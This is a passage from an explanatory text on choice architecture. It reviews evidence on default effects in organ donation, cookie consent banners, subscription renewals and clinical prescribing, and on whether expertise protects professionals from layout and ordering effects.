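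In the other famous example, published in 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When the state's default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. In *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (2004), Johnson and Goldstein argue that people work out such a decision when someone asks them, so the form of the question affects the answer.

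Their 2003 article also charts consent rates in European countries. Fewer than 30% of people counted as consenting in countries where they had to opt in, compared with more than 95% in nearly all the opt-out countries. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that even Daniel Kahneman misinterpreted the chart. It doesn't show how many organs people donated. For opt-out countries, it also doesn't show how many people said yes, because it counts everyone who hasn't objected.

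That difference is large in England. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of the population has registered a decision to donate and 4% has registered a refusal. By the chart's method, England's consent rate would be 96%.

Donation also depends on how people die, whether a hospital can remove and transplant the organs in time, and what relatives say. In many opt-out countries the family can still refuse, and Steffel and colleagues suggest that relatives may hesitate more when they can't tell whether the dead person wanted to donate or just never filled in a form. Johnson and Goldstein found that donation rates were about 16% higher in opt-out countries after adjusting for factors such as religion and education. If the opt-out policy caused that difference, it matters, but it is far smaller than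 the gap in consent.

Most of the cross-country comparisons that Steffel and colleagues reviewed also favoured opt-out laws. But countries with such laws may differ from others in ways that researchers can't fully measure, so studies that follow the same country before and after a switch are more convincing. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) did this for Argentina, Chile, Uruguay, Sweden and Wales and found no increase. The analysis could include only five of the 39 countries that had switched, mostly for lack of earlier data, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates but can create uncertainty*.

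*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* compares six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in. Donation after death rose by 7%, which was not statistically significant, while donation by living people fell by 29%. The evidence doesn't rule out a modest benefit from opt-out laws, but it doesn't support the idea that changing a form will nearly double the supply of organs.

### The size and spread of default effects

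Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out choices, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no outcomes, making an option the default raised its acceptance rate by about 27 percentage points.

That average doesn't reliably predict what a default will do on any particular page. Defaults significantly increased acceptance in 46 comparisons, had no significant effect in ten, and significantly reduced acceptance in two. Jachimowicz and colleagues attributed 98% of the variation to real differences between studies and only 2% to sampling error. Defaults had a larger effect on consumer purchases than on other decisions, and probably a smaller effect on environmental decisions, perhaps because people hold firmer views about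 the environment.

To test the three explanations, two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design would suggest a recommendation, make the default feel like the status quo, or make switching hard. Effects were larger where the raters saw an implied recommendation or a status quo. Difficulty of switching made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because the raters were guessing from descriptions and few of the studies deliberately varied the effort. Governments and companies do vary it. Chile, for example, first let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

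Selective publication is less obviously a problem for defaults than for nudges in general. A standard test suggested that any missing studies had, if anything, larger effects, and adding estimates for them raised the average effect to 0.80. Such tests can mislead when results vary this much, so a set of trials with complete records would be better evidence.

### Four kinds of default

A pre-ticked box is the easiest default to find. The newspaper might tick "Send me offers from partners" above the button that starts the trial, so that the reader agrees to the offers by pressing the button. A reviewer should open the page as a new visitor, change nothing, press the main button and write down everything the visitor has agreed to. This also catches preselected plans, quantities and sliders.

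A setting that reverts after someone changes it is worse, because it overrides a choice the person has already made. For example, someone turns off automatic renewal, and the next app update turns it back on. A screenshot can't reveal this, so the reviewer has to change the setting, then check it again after logging out, after updating the app, on another device and after a few weeks. Some social media feeds have reset in this way, and a Dutch court has ruled against the practice.

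In a pension plan, a default can also stay in effect after an employee makes her own choice, even if no trick is involved. Many American plans raise contributions every year unless the employee opts out. In the plans that Choi and colleagues studied, employees who picked their own rate apparently stayed on this schedule, so a rate they had just lowered could rise again. Two other administrators, Voya and Empower, stop the increases once an employee changes her rate. Either rule may be reasonable, but employees need to know which one applies to them.

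In cases like the newspaper's trial, missing a deadline counts as consent. Someone who misses a deadline may never have seen the question, whereas someone who leaves a ticked box alone has at least had the page in front of her. The reviewer should find out how many people opened the notice, how long they had to answer, whether they got a reminder, and whether someone who notices late can get her money back. The records should also list silence separately from a yes, because a single field for consent would combine the two groups. The Dutch donor register keeps them separate. Jansen and colleagues report that it lists 34% of adults as saying yes and 24% as having "No objection".

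A remembered choice starts with an answer the person actually gave. A reader ticks "Don't ask me again" when she buys an old article for $2, and the newspaper charges her card for later purchases without asking. This is convenient as long as those purchases resemble the first, but she may not have expected her answer to cover a $96 renewal. The reviewer should compare the most expensive purchase the answer covers with the one the reader saw when she gave it. It also matters whether the permission expires, whether she can find and delete it, and whether the newspaper remembers a no as reliably as a yes. Vanguard, another pension administrator, is more cautious. When employees change their contribution rate, it asks them again whether they want annual increases, with their previous answer preselected.

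### If some default is unavoidable

When the trial ends, the newspaper needs a default for readers who don't respond. Either renewal or a move to the free edition would meet that need. To defend the default it picked, the newspaper has to compare the mistakes each one would cause.

Suppose 1,000 readers do nothing, and 200 of them would have wanted the annual plan. If silence means renewal, the newspaper charges 800 people $96 each for something they didn't want. If silence means the free edition, 200 people lose full access until they subscribe. The second mistake affects fewer people and is easier to fix. If 900 of the 1,000 wanted the plan, renewal would be easier to defend, provided that the other 100 could get a refund. The same comparison applies to organ donation, where both mistakes are much graver. An opt-in default loses willing donors, and an opt-out default may take organs from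 people who objected but never said so.

The alternative is to require an answer. Steffel and colleagues distinguish active choice, where a form asks for a yes or no, from mandated choice, where an office won't process the form without an answer. Active choice usually still has a default, because an authority will normally treat someone who skips the question as a non-donor. A reviewer should therefore check what happens to a person who closes the page without answering.

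In 2009, Gabriel Carroll and co-authors reported on a company that had required new employees to decide whether to join its pension plan. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to opt in, and there was no default to steer people towards a single savings rate. They concluded that requiring a choice is best when people tend to procrastinate and want different things. They thought automatic enrolment was better when many people know little about finance.

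Requiring a choice takes up everyone's time, even when the default would have suited them. It can also lead people to guess. The employees in Madrian and Shea's study could choose any contribution rate up to 15% and divide the money among nine funds, and someone who has to decide all that before continuing may click on anything. Others have no answer to give. Johnson and Goldstein noted that when Virginia required people to answer a question about organ donation, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. And if the newspaper blocked every article until the reader picked a plan, the required choice would itself obstruct the reader.

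The newspaper can limit these drawbacks by requiring an answer only from a few hundred randomly chosen readers, with nothing preselected, and using the results to set the default for everyone else. Jachimowicz and colleagues similarly recommend a forced-choice group to learn what people would choose without a default. In the organ donation experiment, 79% agreed when there was no default, which was close to the rate in the opt-out group and far above the rate in the opt-in group. This suggests that the opt-in default was the one that misrepresented people's wishes. If most of the newspaper's sample picks the free edition, the newspaper can no longer defend automatic annual renewal as its best guess at what silent readers want.

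## Comparing the effort of saying yes and saying no

Automatic renewal keeps readers subscribed if they do nothing. A reader who wants to refuse has to act, and the newspaper can make that easy or hard. A reviewer can check this by comparing how much effort it takes to accept and to refuse.

Suppose the newspaper also has a European website with a cookie banner. Cookies are small files that a site stores in a visitor's browser. Some keep her logged in, while others let advertisers follow her from site to site, which under European law requires her consent. The banner has a large blue button, "Accept all", and a grey link, "Manage options". To refuse, she clicks the link, switches off "Analytics", switches off "Advertising", and clicks "Save my choices".

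The reviewer opens the site in a fresh browser and follows each answer to the point where the site treats it as final.

| Measure | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1 | 4 |
| Screens | 1 | 2 |
| Words on those screens | 50 | 250 |
| Time to read them at 250 words a minute | 12 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Typical time for volunteers who skim | 4 seconds | 15 seconds |

He needs all of these measures because each one leaves something out. A click count excludes forced waits, like the ten-second screens in the identity-theft experiment, and timing people who skim underestimates the work of reading carefully.

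Next he compares the buttons for size, contrast and wording. "Accept all" is bigger and brighter than the link, and its wording makes clear what it does. It isn't clear from "Manage options" that the visitor can refuse there. A visitor in a hurry may click "Save my choices" before moving the switches, which accepts everything.

He should also check how long the site stores each answer. If it stores a yes for a year but shows the prompt again at every visit after a no, a weekly visitor needs one click to accept for the year and 208 clicks to refuse. Finally, he should count the steps needed to reverse each answer.

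The reviewer leaves out any step that an answer can't work without, such as giving an address when ordering flowers. Neither answer to a cookie banner needs extra steps, so a fair banner could put "Accept all" and "Reject all" side by side in the same style.

### When refusing takes another screen

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, applied a simple version of this count to real consent banners. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect in 2018. In September 2019 the team's software visited the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom and collected banners from 680 that used one of the five leading suppliers of consent software. A banner passed if consent required a clear action, refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional boxes were pre-ticked.

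"Dark Patterns after the GDPR" (2020) tested cookie consent pop-ups on 680 popular UK websites against three legal requirements: consent had to be explicit, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional boxes could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% let visitors refuse everything in as few clicks as they could accept. The test did not cover colour, button size or the quality of the information, so the share that fully complied with the law was probably lower.

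The team then measured the effect of removing the "reject all" button from the first screen. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent notices to the sites they normally visited. Removing the button raised acceptance by 22 percentage points when the notice blocked the page (95% confidence interval 15 to 29) and by 23 points when it did not. In 93% of cases, participants never went past the first screen. Some said afterwards that the notice had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on the second screen.

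Forty people is a small sample, and most were young and university-educated. Many came from a computer science mailing list, so they may have been better than average at finding a hidden option.

Extra clicks seem to deter people less when all the options are in view. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. Some visitors could decline with one button. Others saw a list of pre-ticked boxes on the first screen and needed five or six more clicks to refuse everything, yet about as many did so. People determined to refuse will apparently make some effort if they can see what it involves, while hiding the refusal catches people who would have refused had they seen the option. The two studies differ too much to prove this, but they suggest that a reviewer should worry more about an extra screen than about an extra click.

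Utz and colleagues also showed some visitors the same boxes unticked, so that refusing everything took one click and accepting everything meant ticking each box first. Among visitors who either accepted or refused all the categories of cookie, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were pre-ticked and 0.16% when they were not. Data from Cookiebot, a supplier of consent notices, showed a similar gap across 2,000 websites (98.84% and 5.59%). The default and the effort changed together, so these figures can't separate their effects. They do show that unticked boxes also steer visitors, in this case toward refusing. European law allows this because it requires a clear action from anyone who consents.

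### Colour, order and wording

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) compared six cookie banner designs by recruiting American consumers to install a browser extension that showed them the designs as they browsed. The extension carried out people's choices wherever it could, so their answers had consequences. On a plain banner with all the options visible, people accepted all cookies 65% of the time on sites the researchers had assigned and 61% of the time during a week of their own browsing.

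Hiding "reject all" behind another click reduced rejections by 17.8% on the assigned sites and 9.4% in ordinary browsing. Moving "accept all" to the top raised acceptance by at most 3.8%, and greying out the other options raised it by less than 2%.

Other experiments found larger effects of colour, but they made different comparisons. When Utz and colleagues showed mobile users a notice whose only button was "Accept", highlighting the button raised the share who clicked it from 39.2% to 50.8%. These visitors could not decline, so the extra clicks came from people who would otherwise have ignored the notice. The BeanStocks experiment compared its grey reject button with a bright red one. When a banner clearly shows both answers, colour probably matters much less than the number of screens.

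There is less evidence on wording. Utz and colleagues told some visitors that the site "uses cookies" and others that it "collects your data". Slightly more people responded to the first version, and a link to the privacy policy did not significantly change the number who responded. Neither wording shamed anyone or used a double negative, so we can infer little about manipulative language from this result. Farronato and colleagues left persuasive wording out of their experiment because it can vary in too many ways.

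Both teams also found that people misunderstand what their answers do. In ordinary browsing, closing the banner was the most common response after accepting. 52.2% of Farronato and colleagues' participants believed it meant rejecting cookies, but most American sites treat it as acceptance. Of 94 people who told Utz and colleagues what they thought "Decline" would do, 28 expected to lose access to the site. If the newspaper treated closing the banner as a refusal, it could correct both mistakes with one sentence, such as "You can read the site either way, and closing this box means no."

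### Banners after the fines

France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million over a banner that, according to *Cookiescanner* (2023), showed the option to refuse only after a first click. It also fined Facebook about $68 million. The privacy group noyb added pressure by announcing more than 500 complaints about banners in 2021 and another 226 in 2022, according to notices cited in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026).

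Many banners still make refusing harder. In *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) used software to visit 14,000 websites between January and October 2025. Of the 838 banners they found in their European Union sample, 61% made refusing less visible than accepting or required more clicks to refuse. In the British sample from 2019, about 87% of sites had failed a similar test. Banners may well have improved, but the two studies used different software and covered different countries.

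The 61% is also uncertain. The same software found no banner that highlighted the accept button and none that made visitors open a second screen to refuse. It is hard to see how both results could be right if refusing was harder on most banners. They also fit badly with an earlier analysis of the top 500 German websites. *Senseful Consense* (2026) reports that 86% of the sites in that analysis that offered a "reject" option used visual design to favour accepting.

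A site can make refusing cookies take as few clicks as accepting them and still ignore the refusal. Singh and colleagues found that 23% of the European banners failed to stop cookies after a refusal. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites a larger study of 97,000 European websites, in which 65.4% of those with a reject option still set analytics or advertising cookies after visitors refused. A reject button that doesn't stop these cookies is a false claim, which a reviewer can catch by checking which cookies the browser holds after a refusal.

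Other sites let visitors refuse at first but make it hard to withdraw consent later. The GDPR requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. Singh and colleagues' software found no way to withdraw on 42% of the European sites with banners. It classed withdrawal as hard on another 275 sites, though that label covers any site whose first screen doesn't mention the right to withdraw, even if withdrawing is quick. One remedy is a permanent button for changing the answer. In *Okay whatever*, Habib, Li and colleagues (2022) tested 12 designs on 1,109 people. They favoured one that combined such a button with a notice that lists the cookie options directly and blocks the page until the visitor answers.

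### Paying to refuse

Some publishers now let visitors refuse tracking only if they pay, a model known as "pay or consent" or "pay or okay". Singh and colleagues found it on 72 of the 838 European banners. The German site hoerzu.de charged €4, and the Spanish news site elconfidencial.com charged €36.

The buttons for accepting and refusing tracking may be the same size and on the same screen, so the reviewer has to add the price to his table. Accepting takes one click, while refusing costs €36 and requires entering card details. An ordinary paywall is different because it charges for the journalism whether or not the reader agrees to tracking.

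Publishers argue that they offer a clear choice between two ways of funding their work. Critics reply that consent isn't freely given if refusing costs money. According to Singh and colleagues, most regulators and scholars agree with the critics, but the law sets no standard price and the model's legality remains unclear.

If tracking earns the newspaper €1 a month from each reader, charging €1 a month to refuse tracking replaces the lost income, while charging €5 mainly discourages refusal. The newspaper could also offer readers who refuse tracking a free version with advertisements chosen to suit the article instead of the reader.

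### The European Union's plans

Even fair banners take up people's time. Farronato and colleagues' participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a plain banner and visited 53 different sites a week. If every site had a banner, that would come to about six and a half minutes a week, worth roughly $4 at the average American wage. Having to open the settings increased the time by more than 50%.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed reducing this burden in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Sites would have to let people say yes or no with a single click and respect the answer for at least six months. According to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, people could eventually set their preference once in their browser, and sites other than news media would have to follow it.

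Farronato and colleagues estimate that a ban on manipulative banners would be worth about $0.60 per person per week compared with current American practice, and that a browser-level choice would be worth $3.70 more than the best banner. The first figure assumes that closing a banner counts as accepting, which European law doesn't allow. Both estimates depend on a model that infers what people want from what they clicked and what they believed.

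The Council, which represents the member states, rejected the browser setting when it agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It would instead widen the list of uses that need no consent, including some audience measurement and security functions. Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit* reports that the Council's text keeps one-click refusal and stops a site from asking again about the same purpose for four months. The weekly visitor who needed 208 clicks to refuse for a year would need three. The text neither bans "pay or consent" nor approves every form of it.

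Opponents of the browser setting feared it would reduce advertising income. In *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem*, Kollnig (2026) says Google warned governments of a collapse. He points to the Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that websites must honour in California and other American states, where online advertising has survived. But that signal covers only the sale and sharing of personal data, so it is a weaker test than the European plan would have been.

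None of this is law yet. The European Parliament still has to agree on its own position, expected in February 2027 according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and then negotiate with the Council.

### What sellers earn from forgotten subscriptions

When a subscription renews automatically, a customer who no longer wants it keeps paying until she notices and cancels. Suppose she pays $10 a month and values the service for six months. If she canceled on time, she would pay $60. If she has only a one-in-seven chance each month of remembering to cancel before the next payment, she will make six more payments on average, doubling the seller's revenue from her to $120.

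Real customers may be about that forgetful. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) studied ten subscription services using data from a large payment card network. When a customer's card expires or the bank replaces it, she has to renew actively to keep her subscription, so doing nothing that month ends the subscription instead of continuing it.

IntoTheMinds' *Subscriptions*, which summarises the 2023 version of the research, says that retention normally fell by about 2 percentage points a month but dropped from 75% to 55% when customers' payment cards were replaced after a year. More than a quarter of the remaining customers left when staying required a decision.

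Einav and colleagues estimated that obstacles to cancelling, including forgetfulness, roughly double sellers' revenue on average from a given group of initial subscribers. The 2023 version of their paper estimates that inattention raises revenue by between 14% and more than 200%. The researchers also found more inattention among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, which they treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

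Entering a new card number also takes effort, so some of the customers lost at card replacement may have wanted to keep the service. The estimates also hold the number of initial subscribers fixed, but some people might never sign up for a service they expect to have trouble leaving.

The right remedy depends on why people fail to cancel, as Strulov-Shlain points out in *Discussion*. Einav and colleagues modelled two reasons, inattention and switching costs. A newspaper subscriber who has forgotten her subscription needs a reminder before the newspaper charges her, because she won't be looking for a cancel button. An easier button does help someone who remembers but dreads the phone call. American regulators' complaint about Amazon's cancellation process concerned this second problem. The newspaper can address both by sending a reminder with a link that cancels in one click.

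### When friction protects people

The newspaper may say that its phone call protects readers from cancelling by mistake, just as a confirmation step in a photo program protects people from accidentally deleting all their pictures. Confirming takes a second and can prevent a permanent loss.

A mistaken cancellation is much easier to repair than a mistaken deletion, because the reader can subscribe again. If she might lose a discounted price, the newspaper can say so on the cancellation page and give her a week to undo the cancellation. This protects people who cancel by mistake without delaying anyone else. An undo period is less useful for deletion if the user wants the data gone at once, for example before she sells her phone.

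A reviewer can check whether a newspaper guards against mistakes that would make it money as carefully as it guards against those that would lose it money. If it requires a password to stop strangers from cancelling someone's subscription, it should also require one for upgrades to a more expensive plan, since a stranger could make that change too. A photo program deserves the same scrutiny if its owner charges for storage, because the owner then earns money when users give up on deleting their photos.

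The newspaper should also find out whether the friction works, because the confirmation step in Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment showed that good intentions aren't enough. It could contact readers who gave up on the phone line and ask whether they still wanted to cancel. If most did, the call blocked a decision they had meant to make. If the newspaper wants to prevent costly mistakes, the card-replacement evidence suggests starting with renewals, by asking readers to confirm before it charges them another $96.

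## Whether expertise protects the person who chooses

Most of the people in the experiments so far were shoppers, voters or paid volunteers choosing something they knew little about. A doctor picking a drug knows far more, but the layout may still influence her choice. One reason to think so is that the mechanics overlooked ignition faults when the diagram left them out. Researchers have also tested doctors, economists and philosophers.

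Expertise could protect people in two ways. An expert may already know what she wants when she opens the page, so the layout has little effect on her choice. Or she may have no settled view but notice that the layout is steering her and correct for it. The evidence is much better for the first than for the second.

### Preset opioid quantities

Hospital software often fills in part of a prescription automatically. In an emergency department in Memphis, the default quantity for a common opioid painkiller was 20 tablets. The hospital had introduced this default to save time, and prescribers could change it. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) compares the four months before the hospital removed the default in 2018 with the four months after.

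*Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* (Johnson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines a San Francisco emergency department that lowered its default opioid prescription from 20 tablets to 12. *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities* (Delgado, Shofer and colleagues, 2018) examines two emergency departments where prescribers typed in the quantity themselves until the software was set to a default of 10 tablets.

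| Study | Change to the preset | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord and colleagues | 20 → none | Average tablets | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| Johnson and colleagues | 20 → 12 | Average tablets | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| Delgado and colleagues | None → 10 | Prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets | 20.6% | 43.3% |

Before-and-after comparisons like these can't rule out other causes. American doctors were under growing pressure to prescribe fewer opioids, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

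*Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns* (Montoy, Coralic and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that randomised the preset number of tablets in opioid prescriptions. According to MDedge's *Default EMR settings can influence opioid prescribing*, 104 prescribers wrote 4,320 prescriptions, and each extra tablet in the preset added 0.19 tablets to the prescription. The figure would be 0 if prescribers ignored the preset and 1 if they always accepted it. Raising the preset from 5 tablets to 15 would therefore add about two tablets, so these prescribers mostly chose the quantity themselves, but the preset still influenced them.

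A larger randomised trial also found a modest effect. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) set the default opioid prescription to 10 tablets, and the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by 7.6 percentage points. In *Effectiveness of clinician-directed default nudges*, Altinger, Jones and colleagues (2025) reviewed six randomised trials of defaults meant to curb unnecessary treatment. They found mostly weak evidence and inconsistent effects, and in one case lowering an opioid default increased overuse.

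Seniority didn't reliably protect doctors in Memphis from the preset's influence. Once the preset was gone, both trainees and attending physicians, the fully qualified doctors who supervise them, wrote about 5 fewer tablets per prescription in the emergency team. In the surgical team, the attendings' prescriptions also fell by about 5 tablets, but the trainees' hardly changed. Lord and colleagues suspect that the surgical trainees had become used to prescribing 20.

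In San Francisco, physicians' prescriptions fell by 1.2 tablets, compared with 2.3 for nurse practitioners and 2.8 for physician assistants. The smaller drop may not mean that expertise protected physicians, because they were already prescribing fewer tablets, averaging 12.2 even when the preset was 20. They may have been better at resisting the old preset, or their patients may have needed fewer tablets.

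The San Francisco department also announced the change in two emails and at two staff meetings, and prescribing still fell. Knowing about a default apparently doesn't cancel its effect. But the announcement also told staff why smaller prescriptions were safer, and no comparison group got the new default without the announcement, so the study can't show how much of the fall came from the advice and how much from the default.

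### Generic drugs and repeated choices

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, tried two ways of getting doctors to prescribe generic drugs instead of brand-name ones. In the first, a doctor who searched for a brand saw only the generic equivalents and had to open another tab to see the brands. This raised generic prescribing by 5.4 percentage points. *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (Patel and colleagues, 2016) describes the second, in which the software added a checkbox labelled "dispense as written" and the patient got the generic if the doctor left it empty. Penn Medicine reports that generic prescribing rose from 75% to over 98%.

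The checkbox probably worked better because it required less of the doctor. Under the first design, she still had to pick the generic from a list, and she could find the brand if she was set on it. Under the second, she could ask for the brand out of habit and the patient would still get the generic. The 98% therefore doesn't show that nearly all the doctors had come to prefer generics.

Penn Medicine's *Default options increase generic prescribing rates* reports that the effect was still there two and a half years later, whereas the early gains from automatic pension enrolment mostly faded. One likely reason is that an employee who dislikes her contribution rate has to change it only once, while a doctor who prefers a brand has to tick the box on every prescription, perhaps thirty times on a busy day.

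### When following the default is sensible

A doctor who accepts a default isn't necessarily making a mistake. If the default is a generic, for example, it contains the same drug as the brand for less money, and a doctor with no reason to prefer the brand can reasonably leave it in place.

Statins, which lower cholesterol, are another good example because patients usually take them for years. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* (2025) reports that when a health system made a 90-day supply the default, the share of prescriptions for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. The share of patients whose statin was changed within the 90 days stayed about the same (2.8% and 2.6%), which suggests that the longer supplies did not leave more patients holding the wrong drug or dose.

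The default also improved on the doctors' own choices by reducing inequality between patients. Before the change, Black and Hispanic patients, patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and people in poorer areas were less likely to get 90-day prescriptions. Afterwards, these gaps closed except the one between Hispanic and non-Hispanic white patients, which narrowed from 19.9 to 6.9 percentage points.

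The 20-tablet opioid preset had no such justification. A doctor might have taken it for medical advice, but the hospital had introduced it to speed up prescribing. A reviewer should therefore ask who picked the number, what evidence they used, and whether anyone has checked how patients fared.

### Adding or removing a treatment

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, posted one of two versions of a case to family doctors in Ontario. A patient with osteoarthritis was about to see a surgeon, and the doctor could also start a new medication. When the survey offered one drug, 72% prescribed it. When it offered two, only 53% prescribed either. (A later paper gives these figures as 47% and 28%, but the gap is 19 points either way.)

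Like the original decoy results, this breaks regularity, because a doctor who thinks the first drug is better than nothing should still think so after learning about a second. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that some doctors found it hard to choose between the drugs and so prescribed neither. They found similar patterns among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about carotid artery surgery, and among Ontario legislators deciding about hospital closures, though only 41 legislators replied.

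Later studies haven't confirmed the result. When Roswarski and Murray (2006), in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, sent an osteoarthritis case to doctors in Indiana, 54.5% prescribed a drug when one was on offer and 56.0% when there were two. The title refers to a difference between doctors who supervised students and those who didn't. Among those who didn't, the share putting off a decision rose from 33% with one drug to 63% with two, while among supervisors it fell from 49% to 37%. Explaining decisions to students may well make a doctor more careful, but there was no overall effect, and a pattern that appears only after dividing 192 people into groups needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

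Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found the opposite of the 1995 result. They gave 402 American doctors an updated osteoarthritis case and a new case about back pain. In the back pain case, a doctor renewing an opioid prescription got an alert suggesting one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead. Across both cases, doctors chose an alternative to the existing plan 44% of the time when they saw one and 62% when they saw two or more.

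This result doesn't break regularity, and the doctors weren't necessarily making a mistake. A doctor who dislikes one anti-inflammatory may be happy with another, so a longer list is more likely to include a drug she would use. But if that were the only reason, more doctors should have switched when offered three or four alternatives than when offered two, and the trial found no clear increase. In the back-pain case, 31% switched when offered one alternative, 55% when offered two, 59% when offered three and 55% when offered four. Each of the last three groups had fewer than 70 doctors, so the trial could have missed a small further rise. Altinger and colleagues suggest that doctors sorted the options into anti-inflammatories and everything else, and took the larger group as a hint. The trial used an ordinary alert, so it doesn't show how doctors would respond to a list of suggestions from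 an AI system.

They also cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and co-authors that changed only how a form grouped the treatments. When the form put the aggressive treatments on one line and listed the preferred ones separately, doctors were 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive one.

In a British hospital, removing an option had a much larger effect. Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013), in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool*, took starch, a fluid given by drip, off a prescribing template. Doctors could still order it elsewhere in the same system, but average use per patient fell from 480 ml to 21 ml. The doctors had already intended to use less starch, and the new template helped them do so. But a hospital could use the same method to hide a treatment that doctors would have wanted.

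### The order of evidence

The first name on a ballot usually has the advantage, but the last medical evidence a doctor sees can have more influence than earlier evidence. Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, described a young woman with pain on urinating to 315 family doctors. Her history and physical examination pointed to a urinary tract infection, while the laboratory results did not. All the doctors got the same facts, but some saw the laboratory results last and others saw the history and examination last.

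Both groups of doctors first estimated the probability of infection at about 67%. Those who saw the laboratory results last ended at 50.9%, and those who saw the history and examination last ended at 59.1%. The experiment doesn't show which estimate was better, but the same evidence can't justify both. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics whenever she thinks infection is at least 55% likely, the order in which she sees the evidence could determine whether she prescribes them.

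Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect of information order on doctors' judgment. Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, found the effect in both more and less experienced doctors. It appeared whether doctors gave a probability after each fact or only at the end.

### Economists and philosophers

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails its new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. Until 2015 it listed them in the order in which staff had finished processing them, which was almost unrelated to quality. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) used this near-random order to measure the effect of a paper's position in the list. The first paper got about 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations. The estimate for citations is imprecise,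 with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 52%.

A paper's position in the NBER's email affected readers with university addresses only slightly less than subscribers as a whole. Skimming the top of a long email is a sensible way to save time, and an economist who does it may still judge the papers she opens very well, but she can't cite the ones she never noticed. In the position model, expertise improves her judgment of an item's appeal but doesn't make her examine every slot. The NBER responded to the findings by randomising the order of the papers.

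Asif-ul Haque and Paul Ginsparg had earlier reported that a paper's position in the listings on arXiv, a website where physicists post new papers, affected how much it was read and cited. Feenberg and colleagues caution that authors may have been able to influence their position in such lists. If ambitious authors time their submissions to come first, their papers may attract readers for reasons besides their position.

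Studies of philosophers provide the most direct comparison between experts and other people. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' judgments roughly as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards. In 2015, the pair found that the effects of order and wording were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on those issues. Making people pause and consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce these effects.

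Moral dilemmas are an unusual test of expertise because philosophers get no feedback showing that an answer was wrong. Most of the clinical studies lack a comparison group of untrained people, so they show that training doesn't make doctors immune to steering, but not how much it helps.

### When expertise helps

People are most clearly protected when they have a firm view about the particular choice. Penn Medicine's doctors overrode the generic default about 2% of the time for most drugs, but 22% of the time for Synthroid, a thyroid drug whose hormone levels are known to differ from those of its generic version. The checkbox was the same in both cases, but with Synthroid the doctors had a medical reason to care which version the patient got.

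A default also changes little when experts already choose the default option. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing* describes a default that brought prescriptions closer to national guidelines at a site where few had followed them, but had no significant effect at a site where most already did.

Redelmeier and Shafir thought the biases they had found were "often mild", according to the Stanford University News Service. Many medical decisions are straightforward, and doctors can consult colleagues and the literature before making the others. Doctors answering a postal survey lack most of that help.

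There is little evidence on whether high stakes protect people. In the carotid surgery case, adding an option changed specialists' answers even though the operation was a serious one. But no real patient was waiting, so this shows only that a serious subject isn't enough to prevent the effect. A surgeon might think harder about an actual operation.

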